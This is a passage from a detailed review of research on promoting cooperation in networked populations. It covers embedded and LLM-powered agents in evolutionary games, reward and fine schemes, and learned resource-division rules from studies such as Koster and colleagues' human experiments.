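Adding more embedded agents eventually reduces cooperation. Fu and colleagues' formula for the long-run share can be written as

λ = ½ + wN / (4(k − 1)) × f × n × Δ,

where w is the strength of selection and N is the total number of nodes. Δ is the cooperator's payoff advantage, the left side of the rearranged inequality minus the right. It increases with s. The number of ordinary neighbours, n = 1 + (k − 1)(1 − s), decreases.

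The remaining factor, f, measures how much choice an ordinary agent has about whom to copy. It is the average of 1 − 1/m over ordinary agents that have at least one ordinary neighbour, where m is the number of ordinary neighbours. An agent with four ordinary neighbours contributes 3/4. An agent with only one contributes zero, because it will copy that neighbour whatever the neighbour earns. As embedded agents fill the network, f approaches zero and λ returns to one half. The embedded agents still make cooperation advantageous, but ordinary agents have hardly any successful cooperators to copy. Fu and colleagues add that too many embedded agents stop cooperators from clustering.

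In the main simulations, which used networks of 800 nodes with four links each, cooperation was highest when embedded agents made up between 0.4 and 0.5 of the network. But these simulations used a cost of only 0.29 times the benefit, so b/c was 3.5 and cooperation nearly met the condition b/c > 4 without help. Maximising the formula for a harder dilemma gives larger shares:

| Four neighbours per agent | c/b = 0.29 | c/b = 0.5 |
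|---|---|---|
| Neutral agents: threshold | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Neutral agents: best share | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Tit-for-tat-like agents: threshold | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Tit-for-tat-like agents: best share | 0.41 | 0.59 |

A manager should therefore not treat "about half" as a general recommendation. For the main simulations, the formula gives 42% cooperation without embedded agents, at best about 56% with neutral agents, and at best about 78% with tit-for-tat-like agents. These percentages depend on the chosen strength of selection and network size, so they do not predict how much cooperation a real population would reach.

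The larger shares in the table are also less reliable. The formula assumes a large population of ordinary agents, and the simulations begin to depart from it for shares above 0.5. In a large random network where every node has k links, the ordinary agents break up into small separate groups once (k − 1)(1 − s) falls to 1. When c/b = 0.5, this happens exactly at the neutral threshold for any k, so adding enough neutral agents to favour cooperation would also break up the population.

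The formulas assume weak selection, a regular network and random placement, and the simulations averaged cooperation over four billion steps, or about five million per node. These conditions are very different from a group of people playing 15 rounds. Even so, the theory is consistent with Shirado and Christakis's finding that cooperation declined with bots that copied their human neighbour's last move. Each person had only one such bot among about five or six neighbours, well below the share that the formula requires at those payoffs.

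### Agents that always cooperate

Earlier research mostly used zealots, agents that always cooperate whatever their neighbours do. Fu and colleagues' formula suggests that zealots are useless if nobody copies them. Cooperators and defectors both receive b from a zealot neighbour, but a cooperator still loses c on each of its k links. The condition for cooperation therefore remains b > ck however many zealots there are.

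In *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots* (Cardillo and Masuda, 2019), ordinary agents could copy the zealots. When everyone interacted with everyone else, zealots still had little effect on the others in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even when they replaced half of the population. In the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best response to a cooperator, zealots moved the whole population to cooperation when they made up about 15% of it. In hawk–dove, where defecting is the best response to a cooperator and cooperating is the best response to a defector, zealots made the others less cooperative because defectors exploited the zealots.

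Networks with hubs gave better results. Cardillo and Masuda placed zealots at random among 1,000 agents who all started as defectors. In scale-free networks, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma rose markedly once zealots exceeded about 25%. Zealots increased cooperation more when payoffs had less influence on which agents were copied, and under one alternative copying rule a critical mass of 30% appeared in every game.

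Unconditional good behaviour can also backfire when the problem is dishonesty. Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026), in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, simulated 900 agents who could be deceivers, truth-tellers or investigators. Investigators tell the truth and also check what others said, which lowers their payoff. Deceivers outperform truth-tellers, investigators outperform deceivers, and truth-tellers outperform investigators because they don't check. Without intervention, the population cycles among the three behaviours. Song and colleagues then fixed some randomly chosen agents as truth-tellers or as investigators.

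| Network | Fixed truth-tellers: share with the most deception | Deceivers among the others | Fixed investigators: share with the most truth-telling | Truth-tellers among the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | 13% | 85.1% | 29% | 66.0% |
| Fully connected | 30% | 70.0% | 20% | 80.0% |
| Scale-free | 2% | 88.8% | 1% | 74.1% |

Fixed truth-tellers gave deceivers a permanent supply of victims. Fixed investigators made deception unprofitable and let the others tell the truth without giving up payoff to check. An intermediate share of controlled agents again had the largest effect, but for a different reason than in Fu and colleagues' model. On the lattice, the effect peaked when the controlled agents had nearly eliminated one of the three behaviours among the others, and adding more started to eliminate the behaviour that had been spreading. The percentages do not carry over to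 cooperation, because one player's gain is the other's loss and the game is therefore not a social dilemma. The finding that exploitable agents help those who exploit them probably does carry over.

Experiments with people have had similar results. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* found that people cooperated with fair agents built on large language models about as much as they did with other people, but not with selfish or altruistic ones. That finding is about cooperation with the agent, but a manager also needs people to cooperate with one another. *AI Agents That Mirror Human Behavior Can Shift Groups Toward Cooperation* (2026), a summary of research at Michigan State University, reports that agents increased cooperation within groups in a public goods game. Those agents reciprocated what others did rather than cooperating unconditionally.

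### Hubs or random positions

Fu and colleagues extended their simulations to agents powered by language models, on networks where some nodes have many more links than others. The language-model agents followed one of three policies:

- Generous agents were slow to punish defection and quick to return cooperation.
- Harsh agents played something like tit-for-tat, but punished for a limited time.
- Insistent agents always cooperated.

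The other agents were simple simulated players, and the embedded agents occupied either random positions or hubs. Fu and colleagues report that cooperation again required a minimum share of embedded agents and peaked at an optimal share. Both shares depended on how strictly the embedded agents policed their neighbours. In another extension, ordinary agents could also copy the embedded ones. Fu and colleagues do not claim that hubs were better than random positions, and they leave open which positions are best.

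The clearest evidence for controlling hubs comes from Bloembergen and colleagues. They controlled 20% of the agents, choosing those with the most links, an average number or the fewest, and compared the results. Controlling the best-connected agents brought cooperation fastest, especially in scale-free networks, where controlling more than the top 10% made almost no further difference. Agents in this model drift towards all their neighbours, including low-earning ones, so a controlled hub can influence many agents at once however little it earns.

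*Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) models agents that hold opinions about cooperation as well as choosing whether to cooperate. Without intervention, a simulated network settled into separate clusters of cooperators and defectors. When the 15 agents with the highest eigenvector centrality became committed supporters of cooperation, everyone ended up cooperating. This was a single example with no comparison to 15 randomly chosen agents, so it is unclear how much the central agents' positions contributed.

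Hubs can still be suitable places for controlled agents, even though Liu and colleagues found that driver nodes tend to avoid them. A hub is poor at sending different signals to different neighbours, but a manager that wants everyone to cooperate can send them all the same signal.

Whether a hub is a good position probably depends on how the embedded agent works. A tit-for-tat-like agent with 20 links changes the payoffs of as many neighbours as five such agents with four links each. A zealot that can succeed only by being copied loses 20c a round at that hub when all its neighbours defect, compared with 4c at a node with four links, so agents who compare total payoffs have even less reason to copy it. Once most of its neighbours cooperate, the hub makes it one of the highest earners in the network. A manager might therefore do better to place zealots inside small clusters first and at hubs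 later, although none of these simulations tested that sequence.

A manager may also find it hard to place its agents at hubs. In a simulation it can replace any node with a program, but in a real network the hubs are usually people or firms whose neighbours chose to deal with them. A new program would have to attract those links itself, so the manager may find it easier to persuade or pay the existing hub.

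## Paying agents to cooperate on a limited budget

A manager that cannot place its own agents in a network can pay the existing ones to cooperate. Agents who calculate their best response settle at a new equilibrium after a subsidy. When agents imitate others instead, the effect of a payment depends on what nearby agents earn, and the manager may have to pay again whenever defection returns.

### Deciding when to pay

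*Cost-effective external interference for promoting the evolution of cooperation* (Han and Tran-Thanh, 2018) studies a manager outside a population of N agents, each of whom plays the donation game with all the others. Agents occasionally change their behaviour at random, so even a fully cooperative population eventually gets a new defector. The manager wants the population to cooperate for at least a share ω of the time, at the lowest total cost.

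The manager pays every cooperator an amount θ whenever t or fewer agents cooperate, and nothing otherwise. If t = N − 1, where N is the total number of agents, the manager pays cooperators as long as at least one agent defects.

An agent that compares itself with another copies it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more the other earned on average per game and β is the strength of selection. In the donation game, the manager reaches its target if

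tθ ≥ (N − 1)c + b + (1/β) ln(ω/(1 − ω)).

Han and Tran-Thanh used 100 agents, b = 2, c = 1 and β = 0.1. With these values, the right-hand side is 147 for 99% cooperation, so a payment of 5 is enough if t is at least 30, and a payment of 40 is enough if t is at least 4. A payment of 1 cannot achieve even 50% cooperation, because t would have to be 101 and there are only 100 agents.

Only the product tθ affects how much the population cooperates, so the manager can choose the combination that costs least. The expected cost is

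E = ½ Σ [n(1, i) + n(N − 1, i)] × iθ,

summed over i from 1 to t. Here n(j, i) is the expected number of steps that the population spends with i cooperators, starting from j, before everyone behaves alike. The formula gives equal weight to episodes that start with a lone cooperator and those that start with a lone defector. This is a crude assumption, since a population that cooperates 99% of the time would nearly always start with a lone defector.

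Stopping payments early can be expensive, because defection may recover and the manager then has to pay again. For a given θ, the cheapest t was usually an intermediate one. Han and Tran-Thanh found that cooperators could maintain their numbers without payment once they made up about 90% of agents. But defectors always earn more than cooperators in this game, so without payment the last defectors can only switch by chance. At β = 0.1, agents copy someone who earned slightly less almost as often as someone who earned slightly more. At β = 1, they copy someone who earned less much more rarely, and the cheapest plan was to keep paying until no defectors were left.

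### Paying only the cooperators who need it

A manager who knows only the number of cooperators has to pay all of them or none. In *Fostering Cooperation in Structured Populations Through Local and Global Interference Strategies* (2018), Han, Lynch and colleagues compared this global rule with a local one that pays a cooperator only if at most a set number of its neighbours cooperate. They simulated 10,000 agents on a square lattice, each with four neighbours. Two cooperators earned 1 each, a defector earned 1.8 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were zero. This game is milder than the donation game because a cooperator loses nothing by meeting a defector. After each round, agents copied their highest-earning neighbour.

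The global rule worked only if the manager kept paying until more than about 85% of agents cooperated. With a lower threshold, defection returned after payments stopped, payments resumed, and the cycle repeated. The local rule reached full cooperation if the manager paid every cooperator with at least one defecting neighbour. If it paid only those with two or more, the population settled at a mixture of cooperators and defectors that needed constant payments to maintain.

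The payments also had to be large enough. A defector surrounded by cooperators earns 4 × 1.8 = 7.2. Each of those cooperators has at most three cooperating neighbours, so it earns at most 3 + θ, where θ is the payment. When the manager pays everyone, the defector will therefore copy a cooperator only if θ is above 4.2. Under the local rule, Han and colleagues found persistent patterns in which cooperators next to a defector had only two cooperating neighbours, which raised the threshold to 5.2. Between 4.2 and 5.2, it is better to pay everyone. Above 5.2, the local rule is much cheaper, because its cost falls as defectors disappear, while the cost of paying everyone rises.

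When agents instead compared themselves with a random neighbour and sometimes copied a lower earner, the local rule cost about 90% less than paying everyone (a total of 220,000 rather than 2.1 million with θ = 3). A manager that could also see earnings, and so pay each cooperator just enough to out-earn its highest-earning rival, did only slightly better than the local rule.

These simulations had no random changes of behaviour, and payments ended once everyone cooperated, so they measure the cost of reaching cooperation but not of maintaining it. The local rule would probably also maintain it well, since it pays nobody when there are no defectors.

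### Networks with hubs

*Exogenous Rewards for Promoting Cooperation in Scale-Free Networks* (Cimpeanu, Han and Santos, 2019) kept the payoffs and the copying rule but replaced the lattice with scale-free networks of 5,000 agents, who had four neighbours on average. Some networks had low clustering, meaning that an agent's neighbours were seldom linked to one another. In the others, each new agent linked to the agents at both ends of an existing link, which created many triangles. Under a third payment rule, the manager paid a cooperator only if its degree (number of links) was at least a set fraction of the largest hub's.

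| What the manager uses to decide | Low clustering | High clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators in the whole population | Medium payments often reduce cooperation | Small payments, made only when cooperation is low, reach full cooperation |
| Agent's degree | Little benefit unless almost everyone qualifies | Unclear for large hubs |
| Cooperators among the agent's neighbours | Can reach full cooperation, but reduces it over the widest range of settings | Cheap when it pays only cooperators with few cooperating neighbours |

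Without payments, the outcome in highly clustered networks depended heavily on whether the hubs started as cooperators or defectors. A small payment was enough to tip the population towards cooperation. Networks with low clustering already had a lot of cooperation, and the remaining defectors survived around agents with few links, where payments to hubs could not influence them.

Cimpeanu and colleagues contradict themselves about paying hubs in clustered networks. They recommend small payments to cooperators with at least 60% as many links as the largest hub, but also write that requiring more than a minimal number of links brought no improvement unless payments were extremely large. *Does Spending More Always Ensure Higher Cooperation?* (Cimpeanu, Santos and Han, 2023) supports the second claim. A defecting hub earns so much from its many neighbours that a cooperator needs a huge payment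 to compete with it.

Combining the local rule with a low degree threshold cost less than using either rule alone and avoided the payments that reduced cooperation. Cimpeanu and colleagues describe their threshold of 0.05 as leaving out the bottom 5% of agents. If it is a fraction of the largest degree, as in the 2019 study, it leaves out far more. The largest hub in a low-clustering network of this size typically has around 140 links, so the rule would exclude anyone with fewer than seven links, or about nine agents in ten. The result may therefore support favouring well-connected cooperators more strongly than Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest, provided that those cooperators also have defecting neighbours.

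The 2023 study also tested random comparisons, with 2,000 agents. The cheapest successful plans still cost at least ten times less in highly clustered networks. But payments that were too small now reduced cooperation in both kinds of network. The local rule was the most likely to reduce cooperation, but it was also the cheapest way to achieve the largest gains.

### How a larger payment can reduce cooperation

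Cimpeanu and colleagues explain that a medium payment can do harm by helping cooperators survive among defectors without making them successful enough to convert those defectors. The defectors earn a lot by exploiting these cooperators, which leads agents elsewhere to imitate the defectors.

A made-up network of 24 agents, with the same payoffs as in the simulations, shows how this can happen. In each round, every agent looks at one random neighbour and copies it if the neighbour earned more.

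- A hub defects. Its neighbours are 12 fringe agents, who also defect, and two leaders, who cooperate.
- Each leader has four followers, who cooperate and have no other neighbours.
- A supporter cooperates and is linked to all 12 fringe agents, but not to the hub.

Without payments, the supporter earns nothing while each fringe agent earns 1.8 from it, so the supporter defects after the first round. The hub earns 3.6 from the two leaders, less than the 4 each leader earns from its followers, so it starts cooperating when it eventually looks at a leader. The fringe agents then look at either the hub or the supporter, and about half of them cooperate at any time.

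If the manager pays every cooperator 2, the supporter earns more than the fringe agents, so it keeps cooperating and about half of them copy it. That gives the hub about six more cooperating neighbours and raises the hub's earnings to about 14.4. The leaders earn only 6, including the payment, so each one defects the next time it looks at the hub, and its followers copy it a round later.

| Payment to each cooperator | Hub's earnings while defecting | Leader's earnings while cooperating | Cooperators in the end |
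|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 4 | About 17 |
| 2 | About 14.4 | 6 | About 7 |
| 22 | At most 25.2 | At least 26 | 24 |

With a payment of 2, the outcome still depends on chance. In about 15% of runs, the hub copies a leader before it has earned much from the fringe agents, and everyone ends up cooperating. In the rest, the manager keeps paying about seven cooperators each round and gets a worse result than if it had paid nothing. A payment of 22 works because the hub can never earn more than the leaders.

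The example also depends on how agents copy. If they always copied their highest-earning neighbour, the hub would copy a leader in the first round, and the leaders would be safe. Cimpeanu and colleagues still found harmful payments under that rule, but only in networks with low clustering.

### The cheapest mix of rewards and penalties

A manager can also fine defectors. Rewards are expensive when many agents cooperate, and fines are expensive to administer when many defect. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a manager that uses whichever is cheaper at the time. If the two are equally efficient, the manager rewards cooperators while they are a minority and fines defectors once cooperators are the majority.

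Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency of cooperation incentives in evolutionary population games under payoff-observation errors*, calculated the size of a combined incentive u that minimises the manager's total cost in a large population where anyone can meet anyone. A fixed part of u goes to cooperators as a reward, and the rest is a fine for defectors. Under weak selection, the best incentive is 2c, twice the cost of cooperating. In the model, cooperation spreads at a speed proportional to u − c, and the manager's cost per unit of time is proportional to u². The total cost is therefore proportional to u²/(u − c), which is lowest at u = 2c.

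Without the square, cost would simply be the money spent, and the total would be proportional to u/(u − c), which keeps falling as u rises. The manager should then pay as much as it can for as short a time as possible.

Wang and colleagues also let agents misjudge what others earn, and found that such errors can lower the manager's costs. For example, suppose cooperators see only half of what defectors earn, while defectors judge correctly. With b = 2, c = 1 and equal rewards and fines, the best incentive starts at about 2.3 when almost nobody cooperates and falls to about 1.1 as cooperation spreads. Simulations in *Optimally combined incentive for cooperation among interacting agents in population games* (2023) suggest that earlier results of this kind, for agents who don't make such errors, also hold on scale-free, small-world and random networks.

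Aurachman and Punzo (2026), in *Node-Wise Dynamic Optimal Control for Evolutionary Games on General Multilayer Networks*, looked for a separate incentive for each agent. They tested their method on networks of ten agents and report that the best plan can reward one agent while penalising another, but their formula does not support this. Their theorem requires an invertible matrix, and under that condition the network terms cancel out, so each agent receives twice what it currently loses by cooperating. In the donation game that is 2c for everyone, the same as in Wang and colleagues' model without errors.

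The cheapest incentive may not be the best one for the population. In lattice simulations with the local rule, Nguyen and colleagues found that a payment of about 2.6 was the cheapest way to get more than 90% cooperation, but a payment of about 3.0 gave the highest social welfare, defined as the agents' total payoff minus the manager's spending.

The same group compared rewards and fines in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026). A reward stays in the population as income, whereas a fine in this model destroys income. If the two are equally efficient, the paper's formula implies that rewards give higher welfare than fines in a population of 100 when each unit spent is worth more than about 0.09 to the recipient. Fines were worthwhile only when benefits were very high relative to costs, as in an example with a ratio of 25.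 *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024) also found that rewards produced positive welfare under a wider range of conditions than fines.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, when selection is strong, the best reward is either zero or close to the amount that gives cooperators and defectors equal payoffs. This result is less useful than it looks because their measure adds up welfare only while both behaviours are present, leaving out the time when everyone cooperates. A reward can therefore score well by delaying the point at which the population settles on one behaviour, and this delay is longest when neither behaviour has an advantage.

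### Copying rules and motives other than money

A manager would need to know how its agents learn before using any of these numbers. On the lattice, a payment of 3 was enough when agents compared themselves with a random neighbour, but the local rule required 5.2 when they copied the best one. In scale-free networks without payments, switching to random comparisons raised cooperation when clustering was high and lowered it otherwise, so which population needs more help also depends on clustering.

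In almost all of these models, agents also care only about earnings. Aurachman and Punzo add a tendency to conform to neighbours, but they derive the best incentive without this tendency and restore it only afterwards, so they do not show that the plan is still the cheapest for agents who conform. In McKee and colleagues' experiments, cooperation rose even though defecting still earned more than cooperating, so a manager that paid such people the full difference would probably overspend.

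People who notice an intervention could change their behaviour to qualify for it. Cimpeanu and colleagues note this possibility, but their simulations do not allow for it. Under the local rule, a cooperator loses its payment when its last defecting neighbour starts to cooperate, so a cooperator that understands the rule has a reason to keep a defector nearby.

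## Dividing a shared resource among neighbours

The rewards in the last section came from outside the population. A manager with no money to add may still control how agents share what they produce together, for example when a government divides tax revenue or an irrigation authority divides water.

Suppose four agents share a pool. Three contribute 5 each and the fourth contributes nothing. The pool then grows by half, from 15 to 22.5. The manager can divide it equally, divide it in proportion to contributions, or divide a fraction w equally and the rest in proportion.

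| Fraction divided equally (w) | Each cooperator's net gain | Defector's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal division) | 0.625 | 5.625 |
| 0.4 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| 0.2 | 2.125 | 1.125 |
| 0 (proportional division) | 2.5 | 0 |

Everyone gets the same amount from the equal part, so cooperators come out ahead only if the proportional part returns more than they contributed. If r is the pool's growth rate, this requires

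(1 − w)(1 + r) > 1.

Here r is 0.5, so w has to be below one third, however many agents share the pool and however many of them cooperate.

Over a single round, proportional division gives agents the strongest reason to cooperate, but they can contribute only what they have. Proportional division leaves a defector with no other income unable to contribute in the next round, even if it now wants to cooperate. The way one round's pool is divided therefore affects agents' ability to cooperate later as well as their willingness.

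Models that ignore the possibility that agents earn too little to contribute tend to favour rewarding contributors as strongly as possible. In *Performance appraisal promotes cooperation in spatial public goods games*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated 2,500 agents on a lattice, each with a share in five overlapping pools. The pools paid out part of their contents equally and the rest according to scores from neighbours, which were higher for cooperators. When everything was divided equally, cooperation appeared only if the pools multiplied contributions by more than about 3.4. With 40% divided by score, a factor of about 2.0 was enough. Agents with good reputations were also more likely to be copied, which explains part of the improvement. Agents in this model could contribute regardless of past earnings, so cutting the equal part never left any of them unable to contribute.

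### Four people and one pool

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, studied a game in which that drawback is obvious. Four people depend on a pool of 200 units. In each round, the manager can offer each player some of the pool, and the players decide how much to keep and how much to return. A player who receives no offer has nothing to return. Whatever the players return grows by 40%, but the pool can never exceed 200 units, and it cannot recover if it runs out. This is a trust game, because the manager hands over resources without a guarantee of getting them back.

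The pool lasts indefinitely if everyone returns 1/1.4, or 71%, of each offer. A group that did this from the start could keep 57 units a round, or nearly 2,300 over 40 rounds, compared with 200 if it kept everything in the first round.

In the first experiment, 160 groups each played 40 rounds without knowing in advance how many there would be. Forty groups played under each of three fixed rules, and the other 40 played under a manager trained by reinforcement learning. The Gini coefficient in the table measures inequality in what the players kept. It is 0 if everyone kept the same amount and close to 1 if one member of a large group kept everything.

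| Rule | Games in which the pool lasted | Games that ended with all four players active | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (w = 1) | 5% | 5% | About 0.1 |
| Mixed (w = 0.5) | 30% | 30% | About 0.1 |
| Proportional (w = 0) | 60% | 0% | Just under 0.4 |
| Trained manager | 65% | Probably 55% | Just over 0.2 |

Koster and colleagues describe the 55% as a share of the games that lasted, but it is probably a share of all 40 games. The 65% of games that lasted comes to 26, and no whole number of games is 55% of 26, while 22 is exactly 55% of 40. If the figure is a share of the lasting games, only about 35% of all games kept all four players, which is not much better than under the mixed rule.

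The mixed rule did poorly because it did not satisfy the inequality above. At a growth rate of 0.4, cooperators come out ahead only if w is below 0.29. At w = 0.5, a player who returns one more unit gets back only about 0.88 units in the next offer. Proportional division satisfies the inequality, but a player who returns nothing even once receives no further offers. The player is then in a poverty trap, because cooperating requires resources that only cooperators receive. Often several players dropped out early, and in some games a single player was left to maintain the pool.

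Players under the trained manager kept about 150% more in total than players under proportional division, the best of the fixed rules. They also kept more equal amounts, although the manager's training reward did not include equality.

### How the manager learned to divide

In *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase to mean training neural networks to design the rules of auctions, taxes and redistribution. Economists have traditionally worked out such rules by hand. In a second-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so a rational bidder has no reason to misstate what the item is worth. Similar results are hard to prove for more complicated problems, and they may not apply to people who are not fully rational. A trained rule usually comes with no proof, and its success depends on how closely the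 simulated agents used in training resemble people. *Deep mechanism design* describes a simulated economy in which a trained planner taxed every income level at more than 50%, and lower incomes at up to 80%, which few governments would consider.

Koster and colleagues therefore recorded 537 games played by people under various rules and trained neural networks to imitate the players. Each simulated player received as input the current offers, what everyone had returned in the previous round and the size of the pool, and it had a memory of earlier rounds. The manager then played with four simulated players at a time, and its reward was the total amount they kept. Its graph neural network treated all players alike, so it always made equal offers in the first round.

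This approach is circular, which *Deep mechanism design* calls a general paradox. Designers need a good model of people to find a good rule, but to build that model they need to observe people under a good rule. Koster and colleagues dealt with this by repeating the process. They added games played under their successful rules, bringing the total to 990, and used them to train new simulated players and a second manager.

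The first manager divided the pool more equally when it was large and, when it was small, favoured players who returned more. It punished defectors only briefly, typically making them no offers for one to five rounds and then a generous one that gave them something to return. Under proportional division, each offer followed from what the player had just returned. The manager's offers were better predictors of what players would do next, which suggests that it was coaxing them to cooperate.

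### A simpler rule that players preferred

Koster and colleagues condensed this behaviour into one formula. Their interpolating rule mixes equal and proportional division, with

w = (R/200)²²,

where R is the size of the pool. They chose the exponent by testing many values on simulated players. A full pool is divided equally, but w falls to 0.32 at 190 units, 0.10 at 180 and less than 0.002 at 150. Returning resources therefore pays off within a round or so whenever the pool is below about 189 units. Above that, free-riding pays, but it shrinks the pool and makes the rule strict again.

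For example, suppose that one player keeps everything in round 1 and returns 80% from then on, while the other three return 80% throughout. (An offer below 1 is too small to return.)

| Offers to the player who defected once | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 50 | 42 | 47 | 50 |
| Proportional division | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interpolating rule | 50 | 0.9 | 11 | 50 |

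The length of the punishment depends on how much the other players return. If they returned only the 71% needed to maintain the pool, it would stay at 150 units and the defector would remain excluded. The manager can include the defector again only after the other players have rebuilt the pool.

In a second experiment, the interpolating rule and the first trained manager produced equally high totals, and both did better than proportional division. The interpolating rule produced the least inequality. In a third experiment, with 80 groups per rule, the second trained manager produced a higher total than the interpolating rule but again more inequality. Players clearly preferred the interpolating rule. They rated it as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again.

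Some of this preference may come from the instructions. Koster and colleagues explained to players how the interpolating rule responded to the pool, but told those under the trained manager only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. A fairer comparison would have included a description of what the trained manager usually did. Still, a neural network is harder to describe accurately, so the interpolating rule's advantage is probably real in practice, even if it comes partly from the explanation.

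Players can exploit the interpolating rule. In the example, a player who defects once gains 40 units immediately and loses only about 17 over the next two rounds. A player who never returned anything would keep about 23 units a round over the first eight rounds, while the other three would keep about 11 each. The real players knew how the rule worked but evidently did not exploit it enough to make it fail. *Deep mechanism design* warns that neither trained rules nor the training process is guaranteed to withstand strategic participants, who might change their behaviour during data collection to influence the final rule.

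The second trained manager remained effective as players gained experience. In a fourth experiment, groups played three games in a row under either this manager or proportional division. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every further round. The total that players kept rose from the first game to the third under the trained manager. It fell under proportional division, even though players in those groups were told that the pool would last if everyone kept 29%. All participants in these experiments came from the UK and the US.

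Koster and colleagues' players shared one pool and started with equal offers. Division becomes harder when some people start with more. *Deep mechanism design* describes an earlier game in which one player received 10 coins a round and the other three could receive as few as 2. Proportional division preserved the rich player's advantage, while equal division discouraged that player from contributing. A manager trained to win the players' votes rewarded contributions relative to the coins each player had, and gave little or nothing to players who contributed less than about half of theirs. A network creates a similar inequality, because agents with more neighbours belong to more pools.

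### Poverty traps on a network

In June 2026, Oin and colleagues, from Lin Wang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, studied division among agents with stocks of their own. An agent with d neighbours belongs to d + 1 pools, its own and one for each neighbour. A cooperator with stock R contributes a total of

e = (d + 1) + 0.5 × (R − (d + 1)),

divided equally among its pools. An agent with a stock below d + 1 cannot cooperate. Each agent also consumes d units a round, plus 5% of any stock above d, so even a defector needs an income.

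Agents start with 20 units. Under proportional division, a defector with four neighbours receives nothing, and its stock falls to 15.2, 10.6, 6.3 and then 2.2 units over four rounds. It then has less than the 5 units it needs to cooperate and will never receive more, so it cannot switch to cooperating even if it has cooperating neighbours who are doing well.

Oin and colleagues simulated 50 agents with four neighbours each on average, half of them cooperators at the start. Agents copied neighbours who had gained more in the latest round, with some randomness. Under equal division, cooperation had almost disappeared by the end on every type of network. Agents usually ended up equally poor, but on random networks the Gini coefficient approached 1 because a few agents held what little remained. Under proportional division, cooperation rose for about ten rounds and then declined, leaving about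 half of the agents cooperating and a Gini coefficient near 0.65.

Oin and colleagues attribute the decline to accumulated advantage, in which agents with larger stocks contribute more, receive more and push others towards the trap. Another explanation is the limit on each pool's payout, which is 50 times the number of cooperators times the share of members who cooperate. A pool with five members can pay out 250 if all of them cooperate, 160 if four do and 90 if three do.

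If everyone cooperates on a regular network where each agent has four neighbours, stocks level off at about 443. Each agent then puts 45 units into each pool and gets 50 back. The table shows what happens in the next round if one or two agents defect, assuming the agents involved share no other neighbours.

| Gain in one round | Equal division | Proportional division |
|---|---|---|
| One defector | 160 | 0 |
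| Its cooperating neighbour | −10 | 6 |
| Each of two defectors on either side of a cooperator | 146 | 0 |
| The cooperator between them | −42 | −14 |

Under equal division, a single defector does far better than its neighbours, and they will copy it. Under proportional division, a single defector does worse than its neighbours, but a cooperator between two defectors does worse than they do, because the pools return less than the cooperators put in, while the defectors earn nothing. Stocks did not reach 443 in the simulations of proportional division, but the same problem can arise in any pool whose members contribute more than it can return.

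### Training the manager on a network

Oin and colleagues then trained a manager that divides every pool in every round. Its graph neural network takes as input each agent's stock, contribution and degree, and the size of each pool, then applies the same small network to each pool to decide the members' shares. The reward was the average stock in the next round. Training lasted 50 million rounds, in games of 200 rounds each.

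Learning by trial and error is difficult here because a few bad divisions early in a game can cause a collapse that later divisions cannot undo. An untrained manager would therefore spend much of its training on populations where its choices made little difference. Oin and colleagues used simple rules to guide the early stages of training. None of eight training runs succeeded without any of these rules, while seven of eight succeeded with the full set and training to imitate them.

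One of the teachers was an interpolating rule modelled on Koster and colleagues' formula, with a lower exponent of 13 and a separate w for each pool. The trained manager is therefore not independent evidence that mixtures work. However, when Oin and colleagues analysed its decisions, they found ways in which it differed from this teacher.

On scale-free networks, the trained manager brought cooperation to nearly 100%, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3, much lower than under proportional division. Some inequality would be hard to avoid. Oin and colleagues calculated that even if everyone cooperated and each pool were divided equally, the Gini coefficient on a large scale-free network would be 0.31, because agents with more neighbours belong to more pools. An agent with two neighbours would have a stock of about 267, while one with 19 would have about 1,770.

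The manager's reward depended on average stocks and did not directly include cooperation or equality. It encouraged cooperation indirectly, because high average stocks require continued contributions. Oin and colleagues acknowledge that high average stocks can coexist with severe inequality. If equality matters, the manager's objective should probably include it.

### Two rules distilled from the network manager

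To find out what the manager had learned, Oin and colleagues approximated its decisions as a mixture of proportional division, equal division and "self-allocation", which gives resources to the agent at the centre of the pool.

Their first rule, M1, sets the mixture according to the average stock of the pool's members. They fitted it to 40,000 decisions on regular networks. When the average stock is below 17, M1 divides 55% of the pool in proportion to contributions and 40% equally, and gives 4% to the centre. Between 24 and 53, it divides 99% in proportion to contributions. The equal part rises again to about 12% when stocks are near their maximum. This has little effect because members with similar stocks contribute similar amounts, so equal and proportional division give almost the same result.

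The large equal part in poor pools protects agents from the trap. Suppose three members, each with a stock of 20, contribute 2.5 each to a pool, while the other two have almost nothing. The pool grows to 11.25, and the equal part, 40% of the pool, gives each member 0.9. An agent in five such pools receives 4.5 a round, just above the 4 it must consume. But 40% is above the one-third limit, so defectors in these pools gain slightly more than cooperators. The manager apparently weakens the incentive to cooperate for a while so that more agents remain able to do so.

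This is the opposite of what Koster and colleagues' rule does when resources are scarce. The difference is probably that scarcity threatens the shared pool in their game and individual agents on the network. Their single pool cannot recover from zero, so the manager has to favour the players who will rebuild it, and it can bring the others back later with one offer. On the network, agents consume their stocks every round, so a poor agent that receives nothing soon loses the ability to cooperate.

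M1 is also least accurate for poor pools. Its average error there is 0.07 per member, about a third of an average member's share, compared with less than 0.01 for most other pools. The manager clearly treats poor pools differently, but the 40% figure describes the difference only roughly.

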